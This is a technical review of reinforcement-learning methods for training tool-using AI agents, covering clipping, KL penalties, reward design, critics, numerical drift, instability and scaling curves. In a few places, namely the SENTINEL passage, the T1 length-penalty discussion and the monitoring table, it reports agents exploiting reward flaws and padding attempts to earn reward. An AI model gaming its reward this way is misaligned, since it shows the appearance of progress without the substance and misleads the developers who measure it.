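SFT programs leave tool outputs out of the loss because the model should not learn to predict the external system. In RL, including them in the loss would also mean that a failed attempt makes the model less likely to predict the error message the tool returned, and a successful attempt makes it more likely to predict whatever text came back. Neither change helps the model act, and tool outputs can be much longer than the commands that produced them.

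According to *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains an agent to query databases, unmasked training would reward the model for memorizing the contents of particular databases. The mask removes the returned rows from both the ratio and the loss, but the model can still read them when it chooses its next query. Jin and colleagues also apply the mask to the KL penalty.

When *Tool-Star* (2025) removed the mask while training a 3B model with several tools, the model's reward quickly fell to −1. Earlier experiments with a single tool had not collapsed this way, and *Tool-Star* suggests that feedback from several tools makes training less stable. The size of the effect probably depends on the tools, but masking adds almost no overhead, so there is little reason to omit it.

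### How far to loosen the clip

Yu and colleagues compared several versions of GRPO on agents that solve problems with a code interpreter. They started from their SFT checkpoint of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and trained on about 30,000 mathematics, science and programming problems. The table compares their baseline with their best-performing recipe. AIME scores are averages over 32 attempts per problem.

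| | Baseline | Looser recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper clip values | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.28 |
| Penalty for very long attempts | No | Yes |
| Best score on AIME 2024 | 54.7% | 70.9% |
| Best score on AIME 2025 | 40.9% | 68.1% |

The looser recipe matched the baseline's best scores within 100 steps, using about a quarter of the compute. Yu and colleagues changed the clip and the length penalty together, so this comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

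The upper clip should matter because it limits rare choices most, including new ways of using a tool. With a value of 0.2, one batch can raise a token's probability from 1% to at most 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. In the baseline run, entropy (the variety of the model's choices) collapsed early. With the looser clip, entropy rose and then stayed at a higher level.

Yu and colleagues also varied only the upper clip, which gives clearer evidence. At 0.315, training took 60 steps to reach a level that took 100 steps at 0.28. At 0.35, the 4B model improved faster at first but did worse later. They used 0.315 for their final model and concluded that weaker models need a looser clip than stronger ones. However, they tested only two models, from different generations of the Qwen family.

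*ARLArena* shows that training can collapse when the limit is much weaker. Wang and colleagues trained an SFT checkpoint of Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld, the shopping site and the box puzzle, and the base model on mathematics with Python. Two methods, CISPO and SAPO, let tokens keep influencing training after their ratios leave the normal range. On ALFWorld, both improved quickly and then collapsed around step 130. Their average scores across the four tasks were 34.0 and 32.2, compared with 46.2 for ordinary GRPO.

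The damage came mainly from training that kept lowering the probability of tokens in failed attempts after the model had already made them much less likely. When Wang and colleagues excluded those attempts, SAPO's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 25.2% to 76.9%, and CISPO's rose from 54.4% to 78.9%. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' result, because they raised only the upper limit, which applies to successful attempts, and left the lower limit at 0.2. Raising the upper limit modestly therefore looks like a reasonable default, but removing the lower limit looks risky.

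### Whether to keep the KL penalty

The KL penalty pulls the model back towards its reference. *DeepSeekMath* computes it for each token as

$$D = r - \log r - 1, \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}.$$

If the reference model gives a token a probability of 20% and the current model gives it 40%, *r* is 0.5 and *D* is about 0.19. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, while *DAPO* (2025), an influential modification of GRPO, dropped the penalty.

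Yu and colleagues argue that the penalty kept their baseline from exploring new ways of using tools, but they did not test its effect separately. Their coefficient was 0.001, which reduces the penalty in the example to about 0.0002, far smaller than advantages of −0.58 or +1.73. The penalty pulls in a consistent direction while advantages partly cancel, so its effect may add up over many updates. Even so, it seems unlikely to have caused much of the 27-point gap on AIME 2025.

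Wang and colleagues found the opposite on ALFWorld, where adding a KL penalty raised GRPO's success rate by 18 points. A stronger penalty fixed collapse less reliably. With a coefficient of 0.05, SAPO's success rate rose from 25% to 48%, but CISPO's fell from 54% to 38%. The starting model may explain some of the disagreement, since a penalty preserves what the reference model already does well but slows the changes it still needs. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, so a developer should compare short runs with a small penalty and with none.

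### Averaging over attempts or over tokens

The objective above first averages over the tokens in each attempt, then over the attempts. Suppose one attempt has 1,000 tokens and another has 10,000. Both have the same total weight, so each token in the shorter one counts ten times as much. If the longer attempt fails, training penalizes each of its tokens only weakly, which does little to discourage rambling. Token-level averaging, which *DAPO* adopted, gives every token in the batch the same weight, so longer attempts have more influence.

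In Yu and colleagues' experiments, token-level averaging beat a sequence-level recipe by about four points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for the 4B model. For the weaker Qwen2.5-7B, the two did about equally well. But the sequence-level recipe also computed the ratio once for the whole attempt instead of once per token, and used much smaller clip values, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging.

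*ARLArena* varied only the averaging method, treating each turn of an attempt as a separate sequence. Token-level averaging scored 46.2 across the four tasks, and sequence-level averaging scored 39.2. The gap was largest in mathematics, where responses vary most in length. On AIME, token-level averaging scored 50.0 and sequence-level averaging 27.6. On ALFWorld, sequence-level averaging did better, succeeding on 72.6% of tasks compared with 62.4% for token-level averaging.

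Wang and colleagues' results also favour the whole-sequence ratio when combined with token-level averaging. GSPO, which combines them, averaged 52.3, the highest score among the clipping methods they compared. So papers that recommend or reject "sequence-level" training may be discussing two separate choices, how to weight tokens and how to limit updates.

### Length penalties and tool bonuses

Yu and colleagues' length penalty is zero until an attempt comes close to the maximum length, then falls linearly to −1 at the maximum. If the maximum were 16,000 tokens and the penalty began at 12,000, an attempt of 14,000 tokens would lose 0.5. This gradual penalty encourages the model to finish before the program cuts it off.

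They also gave a bonus of 0.1 for each tool call. A correct answer scored 1 plus the bonus, so one with five calls scored 1.5. A wrong answer started from −1 and earned the same bonus up to a cap. Every recipe they compared included the bonus, so we can't tell from the experiments whether it helped.

Dividing by the standard deviation can give such small terms a large effect. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, but four make two tool calls and score 1.2, while the other four make three and score 1.3. The standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are −1 and +1. These are the same advantages as in a group where half the attempts fail, so the model would learn to make an extra call as strongly as it learns to solve the task in that group. A length penalty has the same effect when every attempt fails, because the shortest failure gets a positive advantage. A program avoids both problems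 if, before adding bonuses and penalties, it drops any group whose attempts all solved the task or all failed.

Despite the bonus, Yu and colleagues' best models made fewer, more deliberate tool calls. The weaker models called tools often and after little thought, and their calls failed more. This correlation across training runs doesn't prove that limiting tool calls would improve a weaker agent, because more capable models may need fewer attempts to write working code.

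A model already trained for long reasoning can also rely on it too much. As described earlier, one such model stopped calling the code interpreter during RL. Yu and colleagues say that these models try to solve hard reasoning problems internally but do use a search engine when a question needs facts they don't know. For agents that should calculate or test code with tools, the researchers recommend starting from an ordinary instruction-following model.

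### Keeping tasks that the model sometimes solves

The RL recipe and tasks that improved the 4B model barely helped Qwen2.5-7B, whose average reward stayed near zero. The problems were too hard for it, so few groups of attempts included both successes and failures.

Yu and colleagues therefore had the 7B model try each of the 30,000 problems eight times, and dropped those it always or never solved. They sorted the rest by success rate into easy (at least 75%), medium, and hard (at most 25%). Then they chose a set whose mix of easy, medium, and hard problems for the 7B model matched the full set's mix for the 4B model. Training on this set substantially raised the 7B model's reward and lifted its AIME 2025 accuracy above the earlier plateau. They show the gain only as curves, and it is unclear whether removing problems or changing the mix mattered more.

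The filter requires a lot of computation, at about 240,000 attempts, and it discards some problems that the model might learn to solve later. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem fails all eight attempts 66% of the time, so the filter discards most problems of this kind. Yu and colleagues suggest rebuilding the set once the model has improved. The 4B model also learned faster from a varied set, reaching 50% on AIME 2025 in 150 steps with a mix of mathematics, science and code, compared with 220 steps with mathematics alone.

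Many programs, like the one behind TMax, also filter during training. *DAPO* replaces every group in which all attempts succeed or all fail. In *ARLArena*, adding such a filter to GRPO raised the AIME 2025 score from 30.8 to 39.0 but lowered success on ALFWorld from 62.4% to 49.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop on ALFWorld to formatting. Early in training, every attempt in many groups failed, but a penalty for malformed output still gave those attempts different scores, and the model learned the format from these differences. The filter discarded those groups. Keeping failed groups whose scores differ could avoid this problem, but it could also reward short failures if the score includes a length penalty. SFT that makes the format reliable before RL would reduce the need for such groups.

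A task with mixed outcomes may still teach the agent nothing useful. In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B customer-service agent and tested it on the retail tasks of a successor to τ-bench. SFT raised the agent's success rate from 66.4% to 74.3%, but RL on a broad set of generated tasks then lowered it to 68.1%, even though the program filtered out uniform groups. They suggest that the agent may have started repeating the same tool calls or exploiting flaws in the reward.

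RL worked better when the tasks targeted the agent's own mistakes. At regular intervals, a language model looked for patterns in the failed attempts, and another wrote up to ten new tasks to train the agent on those weaknesses. If the agent often picked the wrong version of a product, for instance, the new tasks involved products with similar names. This raised the success rate after SFT from 74.3% to 78.1%. The result comes from one domain and one small model, but it suggests that a developer should read a sample of failures before adding more tasks.

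### A complete run from 11% to 39%

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first large runs on real software tasks, at the company Nebius. Later work has achieved better results, but this run is still a useful example because the team tested the model after every stage. SWE-rebench is a collection of similar tasks, and its May and June sets were not in the training data.

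| Stage | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Verified, pass@10 | SWE-rebench, May | SWE-rebench, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After rejection fine-tuning | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After the first round of RL | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After the second round of RL | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

The starting model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which often failed because it wrote commands in the wrong format. Golubev and colleagues kept 7,249 of 21,336 tasks from public Python projects, removing those with unclear descriptions, very large changes or faulty tests. They ran each task's tests 50 times to find any that gave inconsistent results.

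Golubev and colleagues began with rejection fine-tuning, a form of SFT in which the model learns from its own successes and needs no stronger teacher. The model attempted each task ten times with a worked example in its instructions, and the 6,548 attempts that passed, about 9%, became the demonstrations. They trained the model for one pass over this data, masking any turn that had caused a formatting error so that the model learned only from valid commands. This stage raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 9.1 points.

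The first round of RL added 15.2 points, more than half of the total gain. In each iteration, the model made ten attempts at each of 300 tasks, with up to 40 turns per attempt. The update followed *DAPO*, with token-level averaging and clip values of 0.2 and 0.3. When progress slowed, a second round allowed 80 turns and twice as much text, and lowered the upper clip value to 0.26. It used only 2,028 tasks, leaving out those the model had never solved or had solved at least two thirds of the time.

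The second round added 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified but made no clear difference on the newer tasks. Some of that gain may be due to the test conditions, because Golubev and colleagues let the final model read twice as much text as the earlier checkpoints. The whole run took more than 100 RL iterations on 128 H200 GPUs.

The reward was 1 if the agent's change passed the tests and 0 if it did not, minus a penalty for attempts of more than ten turns. In the first round, the penalty grew to a full point at 40 turns, so a correct solution that used all 40 turns scored zero, the same as a quick failure. With the 80-turn limit, a correct solution in 40 turns scored about 0.57. The higher limit thus also strengthened the incentive for longer attempts, and attempts became longer in the second round.

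Golubev and colleagues warn against discarding attempts that run out of space, as other projects do to reduce noise. In their run, many of these attempts were stuck repeating the same actions. Discarding them means the model gets no penalty for looping and may do it more often.

A subtler problem arose midway through the run, when a software update made the program that generated the attempts exclude unlikely tokens by default. Test scores rose at first but fell after five to ten iterations. The ratio in the GRPO objective assumes that the attempts are sampled from the model's full set of probabilities, which was no longer true. Performance recovered once the team turned the exclusion off.

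Even at the time, other models scored higher than the final 39%. DeepSWE, a 32B model also trained with RL and without a stronger teacher, had reached 42.2%. A newer general model from Alibaba, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, scored 46.9% in Nebius's harness with no further training. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has since reached 65.8%.

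## Rewards and stability when tasks take hundreds of steps

The Nebius agent could take at most 80 turns per attempt. Newer agents can make several hundred tool calls, and attempts that long are harder to learn from. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, whether the model wrote 100 tokens or 10,000. Long attempts also take more compute, and a few slow ones can delay a whole batch. Small numerical errors can also accumulate over more tokens.

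In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) dealt with all of these problems when they trained an agent on command-line tasks that could take 300 or more tool calls. Most attempts were far shorter, and the average rose from about 10 calls to about 21 during training. They started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that picks eight of them for each token, so only about 10 billion of the model's 122 billion parameters are active for any one token.

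### From pass-or-fail scores to counting checks

Yang and colleagues ran three main RL campaigns. The table gives each one's best score on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| Reward | Training tasks | Score before RL | Best score after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 14,601 from TMax | 43.8% (starting model) | 47.2% |
| Number of checks passed | 37,484 synthetic tasks, unfiltered | 49.4% (after SFT) | 59.9% |
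| Number of checks passed | 15,000 synthetic tasks, audited | 49.4% (after SFT) | 64.0% |

The first campaign had to use pass-or-fail rewards because its verifiers didn't report individual checks. It raised the number of solved tasks by only three and never reached the score of the SFT checkpoint, which the team had trained separately. The later campaigns started from that checkpoint and gave credit for each check an attempt passed, even if the attempt failed overall.

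Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the campaigns also differed in their tasks, starting points and use of a routing fix described below, so the new reward may not explain the whole improvement. The first campaign also had the same number of tasks as the TMax set before its repairs, when GPT 5.6 Sol judged 92% of the tasks faulty. Pass-or-fail rewards can work on terminal tasks, since Ivison and colleagues used them to train TMax-9B.

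The new reward is simple. If an attempt passes *P* checks, its score is

$$R = \frac{P}{20}.$$

The number of passed checks is divided by 20 for every task, so passing 10 of 20 checks scores 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 scores 0.1. A typical task has four checks, about a tenth of tasks have 20 or more, and the largest has about 35. Yang and colleagues wanted this difference in scores because they had given harder tasks more checks and meant each check to represent a similar amount of work.

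Researchers call a reward like this dense and a pass-or-fail reward sparse. Here "dense" refers only to the range of possible scores, because the model still receives a single score at the end of the attempt.

The formula has some odd effects. Completely solving a four-check task scores 0.2, which is less than the score for passing half the checks in a 20-check task. The final check is worth no more than any other, although the benchmark gives credit only when all of them pass. If the report of individual checks is missing, the program gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so the same solved four-check task could score 1 instead of 0.2.

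Two other versions of the reward failed. One gave a score of 1 for a solved task and 0.4 times the share of checks passed for an unsolved task. Under that rule, passing 10 of 20 checks and passing 2 of 4 both score 0.2, so the reward doesn't reflect the extra work on the harder task.

The other version subtracted a penalty for length. In experiments with a 27B model, the team had seen the agent make its attempts longer so that it could pass more checks. The penalty didn't prevent this, and attempts grew past 50 turns without levelling off. The final 122B run had no length penalty, but its attempts levelled off at about 21 turns.

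### Using a critic to assign credit

T1 used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies. PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict an attempt's final score from what has happened so far. T1's critic was a full-size copy of the language model that outputs a number instead of text. With the settings Yang and colleagues chose, the advantage of token *j* is

$$\hat A_j = R - V(s_j),$$

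where *R* is the final score and $V(s_j)$ is the critic's prediction just before the model writes that token. In the invented attempt below, the agent finds a fault in a program but then breaks the program while trying to fix it. The final score is 0.20.

| What the model does next | Critic's prediction beforehand | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for the fault and finds it | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Makes the edit that breaks the program | 0.45 | −0.25 |
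| Stops without repairing it | 0.20 | 0 |

The bad edit gets the largest penalty, whereas GRPO would give every token the same advantage. But the useful search is still penalized, because the final score was lower than the critic's initial prediction. PPO can instead compare each prediction with the next, which would give the search credit for raising the prediction from 0.30 to 0.45. This method depends more on the critic's accuracy.

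An untrained critic can hurt training more than it helps. Critics are commonly judged by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than a constant. In T1's first campaign, explained variance started at −33.6, meaning the variance of the critic's errors was about 35 times that of the scores it was predicting. It was negative in 30 of the 58 recorded steps. For the final run, the team first trained a critic on the TMax tasks, and its explained variance settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

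Improving the critic doesn't always improve the agent. In the 27B experiments, raising the critic's learning rate made its explained variance positive by step 30 instead of step 50, but the agent's reward stayed flat. Yang and colleagues concluded that the tasks and their checks were the main limit on progress. If nearly every attempt scores zero, a critic can predict that accurately without helping the agent improve.

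PPO's critic lets the program use one attempt per task. With a batch of 512 attempts, PPO can cover 512 tasks, while GRPO with groups of eight can cover 64. GRPO also has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group. But PPO has to train and store a second 122B model.

Yang and colleagues also tried GRPO with the same reward and tasks, and it scored 51.7% at both step 10 and step 20. They argue that long tasks produce too many groups in which every attempt fails. That argument is weaker with this reward, because failed attempts can still pass different numbers of checks. The 20-step GRPO run was also too short to show whether it would have made late gains as PPO did. PPO scored 56.2% at step 10, stayed between 55% and 57% until step 60, and made its next clear gains at steps 70 and 110.

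### When the training program sees different tokens

RL systems usually generate attempts with one program, built for speed, and update the model with another. Both load the same parameters, but they can disagree about what the model did. One cause is token drift, which can happen as follows:

1. The model writes the command `unzip` as two tokens, `un` and `zip`.
2. The harness saves the command as ordinary text.
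3. Before the next turn, the harness converts the whole history back into tokens and produces a single token, `unzip`.
4. The training program reads this new version and adjusts the probability of a token that the model never chose.

The harness can also cause drift by removing earlier reasoning or changing the spacing in a tool call. It processes the agent's history again at every turn, so these changes have more opportunities to occur in a long task than in a short conversation.

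T1's fix, known as token-in, token-out, keeps the exact tokens the model produced. At each turn, the program checks whether the saved tokens match the start of the new history. If they don't, it uses the original tokens for training and takes only the new tool output from the harness. An audit of 1,402 samples found no drifted tokens among those that counted towards the loss, but some drift remained in the model's context. For 2.6% of tokens, the model had seen the harness's version while working, but the training program used the original.

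### When the training program uses different experts

In mixture-of-experts models, the training program can also select different experts from those that generated a token, because the generation and training programs do their arithmetic slightly differently. Suppose the router picks the top eight of 256 experts, and during generation the eighth scores 0.5001 and the ninth 0.5000. The training program might score them 0.4999 and 0.5000. It would then select the ninth expert instead of the eighth, and training would adjust an expert that wasn't used to generate the token. This can happen in any of the model's 48 layers.

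Routing replay fixes this by recording which experts the generating program used for each token and making the training program use the same ones. The training program still calculates how much weight each chosen expert gets, so the router can keep learning. The record takes up about 1.5 kilobytes per token, or 48 megabytes for an attempt of 33,000 tokens, and adds less than 3% overhead to generating attempts.

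Because they used replay, Yang and colleagues turned off the KL penalty. The reference model chooses its own experts, so the penalty would partly measure differences in routing. They also turned off the usual pressure on the router to spread work evenly across experts, since it would conflict with the recorded choices.

With both fixes, the average difference between the two programs' log-probabilities for the same token fell from 0.021 to 0.013. In terms of the probabilities themselves, the difference fell from about 2% to about 1.3%. Some gap should remain, because the model has learned from another batch since it made the attempt.

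These small differences can add up over a long attempt, which can contain 10,000 tokens written by the model. If the differences were independent and equally likely to go in either direction, they would typically add up to about 0.021 × √10,000 = 2.1. The probabilities that the two programs assign to the whole attempt would then differ by a factor of about eight. With a gap of 0.013, the factor would be a little under four. PPO compares tokens one at a time, so it doesn't use this total directly, but a method that computes one ratio for the whole attempt would.

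The published comparison removes both fixes together and gives only the difference in performance, so it doesn't show which fix helped more or how much either one helped on its own.

### What T1 gained from each stage

Yang and colleagues tested the starting model, the SFT checkpoint and the final agent on three benchmarks. Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench gives partial credit, so its scores are the average credit per task rather than the share of tasks solved.

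| Benchmark | Tasks | Before training | After SFT | After RL | RL's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 64.0 | 72% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 100 | 20.0 | 28.3 | 38.0 | 54% |
| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench | 46 | 18.9 | 23.6 | 27.9 | 48% |

The paper emphasizes the 72% figure, but RL contributed only about half of the gain on the other two benchmarks.

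Even the first split is uncertain, because 89 tasks is a small sample. If we treat them as a random selection from all similar tasks, the standard error of the final score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{89}} \approx 0.051,$$

or about 5 points. SFT's gain of 5.6 points is five tasks, and RL's gain of 14.6 points is 13 tasks. If the scores were independent, the standard error of the difference between two of them would be about 7 points. RL's gain is about twice that, while SFT's is smaller than it. Because the models attempted the same tasks, the real uncertainty about each gain is probably lower.

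The final score may also be slightly too high, because Yang and colleagues tested the model on this benchmark every ten training steps and reported the best checkpoint. They say the results for one checkpoint can vary by about three tasks between tests, so the highest result was probably partly luck.

How much each stage appears to contribute also depends on which one we count first. In the Qwen3-8B experiments described earlier, SFT and RL together added 19 points. RL accounts for 6.6 of those points (35%) if we count SFT first, but only 0.9 (5%) if we count RL first.

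Both calculations are correct. SFT made RL more effective, and there is no single right way to divide the joint gain. We can't do the second calculation for T1 because the team never ran RL with the new reward from the starting model. The 72% figure describes how much RL added after SFT. It doesn't show that RL alone could have produced most of the improvement.

The final agent also works for much longer, averaging 94 turns per task in one analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 31.5 for the SFT checkpoint. RL raised the success rate on medium-difficulty tasks from 58% to 78%, but only from 30% to 33% on hard ones. On six tasks that it failed, the agent used 164 to 473 turns before running out of time, while GPT-5.6 Sol used 6 to 40. Longer attempts probably helped on some tasks, but on others the agent seems to have kept going without making progress.

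T1's 64.0% is close to Claude Opus 4.6's 63.8% in the same harness, though the team had trained T1 in it. Larger open-weight models score much higher. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) lists 88.3% for Kimi K3 and 92.8% for SWE-2, a coding model that Cognition trained from K3. Yang and colleagues call T1 the best model in its size range, but Ornith (2026) had already reported 68.5% for a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. These scores may come from different harnesses, so small differences between them mean little.

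### Why other long runs collapse

Training can also be unstable for models that aren't mixture-of-experts. Ivison and colleagues found that TMax runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. Besides using larger groups, they kept the model's output layer in 32-bit precision, which brought the two programs' probabilities closer together. They also chose DPPO, a variant of GRPO that skips tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the programs. It was more stable than GRPO in their early tests.

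The sandboxes were the more surprising cause of instability. Reducing noise from the infrastructure could let training run smoothly for 1,000 steps instead of collapsing at 300.

As described earlier, a sandbox crash can make training penalize sound work, and longer attempts are more likely to hit one. If each tool call had a 0.1% chance of a crash, about 2% of attempts with 20 calls would be affected, compared with 26% of attempts with 300 calls. The model could then learn to make fewer calls even when the task needs them.

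Cognition used numbers with as few as four bits to generate attempts two to three times faster when training its coding models, according to *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*. This widened the gap between the two programs, so the company had to change its training algorithm to compensate.

In *SWE-1.7*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) identify numerical drift and entropy collapse (the loss of variety in the model's choices) as the two main difficulties of long RL runs. Collapse may be more likely when the starting model has already had a lot of RL, as theirs had, but SWE-1.7 still improved substantially.

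Scheduling can also destabilize training. MiniMax's *Forge*, an account of the Chinese company's RL system, reports that attempts can take from seconds to hours. If the program uses attempts strictly in the order they started, one slow attempt can leave the whole cluster idle. If it uses whichever attempts finish first, the early batches contain mostly short, easy tasks.

T1 accepted some of this bias. Its program launched 560 attempts, trained on the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest. The cancelled attempts came disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task, which the new reward was supposed to help with. For its M2 models, MiniMax chose a compromise that *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) calls windowed-FIFO scheduling, in which the program can take finished attempts out of order, but only from a limited section of the queue.

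Hardware faults are routine in runs this long. Each T1 step took nearly an hour, so reaching the best checkpoint took more than four days. A fault with a 1% chance of occurring each hour has about a 65% chance of occurring at least once in that time. Most of the failures Yang and colleagues saw were endless waits, in which one unresponsive machine held up all the others. They set time limits on control messages but allowed more time for large data transfers, which can be slow even when nothing is wrong.

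MiniMax has since gone much further. Its *Forge V2.0*, published on December 4, 2026, describes the system behind the M4 model. The system handles RL with three-trillion-parameter models, million-token contexts and clusters of 10,000 accelerators. If each accelerator failed on average once every five years, such a cluster would have a failure about every four hours. A training program at this scale has to continue through failures, because it would never finish if it waited for a period without any.

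### Signs to watch during a run

No single measurement shows whether a run is healthy. In T1's final run, the average reward levelled off after about 50 steps, but the benchmark score kept rising until step 110. Stopping when the reward levelled off would have left the score about 7 points lower.

Entropy can be misleading too. *RAGEN-2*, by Wang, Gui and colleagues, describes template collapse, in which a model's reasoning looks varied but hardly depends on the task. Entropy measures variety among responses to the same input, so it can stay stable during template collapse. To detect the problem, a developer also has to compare the model's reasoning across different tasks.

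A rising number of turns can mean that the agent is doing more useful work, prolonging tasks to earn reward, or forgetting what it has done. In one T1 campaign, a configuration error caused 98.3% of full history summaries to fail. The agent kept only a short fragment of its history and repeated finished work, and the average attempt grew from 22 turns to 30. A length penalty would not have restored the missing history.

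| Sign | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The log-probability gap jumps | The two programs disagree about tokens, experts or arithmetic. A slow rise can be normal learning. | Load identical parameters into both programs and measure the gap again. |
| The critic's explained variance stays below zero | The critic is adding noise to the advantages. | Train the critic for longer before updating the agent. |
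| The critic improves but reward and test scores stay flat | The tasks are too hard, or the checks miss partial progress. | Look at the range of scores and add easier tasks or finer checks. |
| Entropy falls quickly | The model is no longer exploring. | Try a slightly higher upper clip or more varied tasks. |
| Entropy is steady but the reasoning is similar on every task | Template collapse | Compare reasoning across tasks and check whether it uses their details. |
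| Turns keep increasing | Useful work, padding or lost history | Read some long attempts and look for repeated work. |
| Tool calls fall towards zero | Interaction collapse, or sandbox faults that penalize long attempts | Check whether the tasks need tools and how often calls fail. |
| More attempts crash, time out or get cancelled | Noisy sandboxes, or a growing bias towards short tasks | Record the losses separately for each type and length of task. |

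When the reward drops suddenly, the sandboxes are a good first thing to check, because a developer can test them without the model. If a reference solution that passed before training now fails, the problem is in the environment, and changing the learning rate or the clip won't fix it.

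## How results grow with data, compute and model size

When an agent's score levels off, a developer can collect more demonstrations, build more RL tasks, run RL for longer or start from a larger model. These options have very different costs. Developers can choose between them with the help of scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small training runs to predict the results of larger ones. Developers have used them for pretraining since 2020. Researchers began fitting them to RL on language models much later, and few of the results cover agents that use tools.

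### More demonstrations help until the tasks repeat

Raoof and colleagues found that increasing the number of demonstrations from 31,600 to 100,000 raised Qwen3-32B's score from 48.0 to 55.7 on their 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, and from 21.2 to 26.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. If the trend continued, further gains of the same size would take about 316,000 demonstrations, which is more than they tested.

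The gains were less even across benchmarks at 8B. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 raised Qwen3-8B's score from 22.7 to 38.9 on the full SWE-bench Verified, but only from 7.9 to 10.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its score on a test of calling functions correctly fell from 79.4 to 65.9, and its average over seven benchmarks rose by just three points.

The content of the extra examples matters as much as their number. Adding more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping, but rewording the tasks led to further gains. Adding new sources of tasks helped less reliably. With 100,000 examples, the 32B model scored 45.3 on the SWE-bench sample when the tasks came from four sources, 49.0 with eight and 40.3 with sixteen. The lower-ranked sources were weaker, so the extra variety lowered the quality of the data.

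*Klear-AgentForge* (Qi Wang, Hongzhi Zhang and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the finding about repeated tasks. The team trained models on software tasks with either one demonstration per task or several, and the models did about equally well either way at each dataset size. The amount of repetition probably explains the difference, because a few demonstrations of a task can show different ways to solve it, but the twentieth probably adds little. The full Klear-AgentForge set had about 66,000 demonstrations of at most 12,000 tasks, or roughly five or six per task. In the OpenThoughts-Agent data, if the source with only 997 tasks supplied a quarter of 100,000 examples, each of its tasks appeared about 25 times.

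### A curve for RL compute

The most thorough study of RL compute is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing RL methods, combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, and found that its results follow an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

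Here $R_0$ is the model's success rate at the start, and $R_C$ is its success rate after *C* GPU-hours of RL. The other three numbers describe the training recipe:

- *A* is the ceiling, the success rate that the model approaches but never passes.
- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- *B* is the steepness. A higher value means that most of the gain comes within a narrower range of compute.

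The longest run trained an 8B model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 64.5%, a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.70. With these values, the formula gives the share of the total gain at each point.

| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,909 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |

The second 50,000 GPU-hours therefore add about 5% of the total gain. Since that total can't exceed 64.5 points, they add at most about three points.

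Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve using only the first half of the run, and the second half followed the prediction closely. They did the same for a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama 4 Scout, predicting its results up to 45,000 GPU-hours from the first 16,000. When they instead fitted the 8B run with a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

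Even an early prediction can require a lot of compute. The prediction for the longest run needed 50,000 GPU-hours of results, and the fit excludes the first 1,500 because training is too irregular at the start. The whole RL run in the OpenThoughts-Agent project took about 1,100 GPU-hours on older chips, so a developer working at that scale would have no usable data to fit.

For a small project, the study is more useful as a warning about comparing recipes on short training runs, because the recipe that leads early can level off at lower performance.

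| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, standard settings | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| 8B, larger batches | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| 8B, longer responses allowed | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Larger batches and longer responses both raise the ceiling, but they need more than four times as much compute to reach the midpoint. A developer who stopped at 5,000 GPU-hours would reject both. Three runs with identical settings had ceilings within about two points of each other, so the 3.5-point difference is probably real.

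Most other choices affected how fast the model improved more than they affected its performance ceiling. Keeping the output layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe, but removing the 32-bit precision from the finished recipe made little difference to the 8B model. Other parts of the finished recipe had apparently fixed the same instability.

In each task, the model wrote one long response to a mathematics or programming problem without using tools, and a program checked it. Khatri and colleagues leave agents that act over many turns to future work, and their recipe may not transfer unchanged. They chose CISPO as the most robust way to limit updates, but in the *ARLArena* experiments described earlier, training with CISPO collapsed on simulated household tasks after about 130 steps.

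### An agent that ran out of useful tasks

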